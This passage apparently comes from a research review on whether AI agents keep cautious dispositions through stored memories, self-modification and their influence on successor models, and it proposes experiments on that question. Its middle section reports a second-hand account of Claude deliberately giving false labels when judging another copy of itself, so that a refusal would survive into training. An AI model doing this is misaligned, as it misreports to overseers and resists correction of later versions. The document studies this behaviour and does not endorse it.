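| Decisive description, no memories | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, with memories | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memories kept | 4.0 | 5.4 |

About two thirds of the shift towards decisiveness remained after Tallam restored the careful description ($(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0)=0.68$). However, no agent collected the same memories under the careful description, so the lasting change may reflect what the users had asked for. The experiment suggests that a cautious description can lose its effect because of an agent's stored memories. It does not suggest that a cautious agent would choose to become less cautious, because the agent decided which memories to store but Tallam chose both changes of description.

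*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closer to testing how a disposition affects self-improvement. Coding agents given opposing values, openness or conservation, differed significantly in performance, and later versions inherited code containing choices those values had encouraged. Self-modification narrowed the performance gap, but the agents may not have abandoned their values, since different approaches can reach similar scores. Preferring conservation is also different from planning for the worst case.

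### Protecting a disposition in later models

A model can influence its successors without editing anything if developers use its behaviour or judgements in training. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude judged whether another copy of itself had complied with an instruction. The copy had refused, so the correct label was "non-compliant". But the judge learned that this label would make the refusal a negative training example and similar refusals rarer in future versions.

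Claude often gave the wrong label, reasoning that this would protect the refusal. When Anthropic reversed the effect of the labels on training, wrong labels from Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4 to 3.3 (apparently percentages). The account is second-hand and omits the number of trials, but such a large drop would be hard to explain unless the model chose labels for their effect on later versions. Refusing can be a form of caution, so this is some evidence that a model may try to pass on a cautious disposition, even by giving a false answer.

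### The experiments that are missing

No published experiment seems to have given an agent with a worst-case rule or a pessimistic prior the choice of replacing it. Apparently, no one has tested whether a worst-case agent would give something up to bind its later self, refuse free information that would widen its range of probabilities, or build a bolder successor when delay is the worst case. It is also untested whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented edits to itself, as one might infer from Cohen and Hutter's theorem.

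The trap bandit could provide a simple test if it had an extra action that handed all later choices to a Bayesian agent. Based on Aryal and colleagues' figures, the infra-Bayesian agent should refuse a replacement that gives the risky world a probability of 1%, because the replacement's median regret in that world was about 600 higher. It should be nearly indifferent to one that gives the risky world a probability of 99%, which did equally well in the mostly risky setting. An agent that accepted this second replacement would have given up its worst-case rule without doing worse by its own standard.

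For language models, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) contains a scenario that researchers could adapt. In it, a second deployment is being prepared from the model's current configuration, and the options for what to keep are its parameters, its conversation history and memory, its archive of earlier versions, its long-term objective and its stable preferences. An experimenter could train one model to plan for the worst case and another to average over possibilities, then ask each which decision rule the new deployment should have. To check whether the answers depended only on the question's wording, the experimenter would also have to install the chosen rule and show the model its effects.
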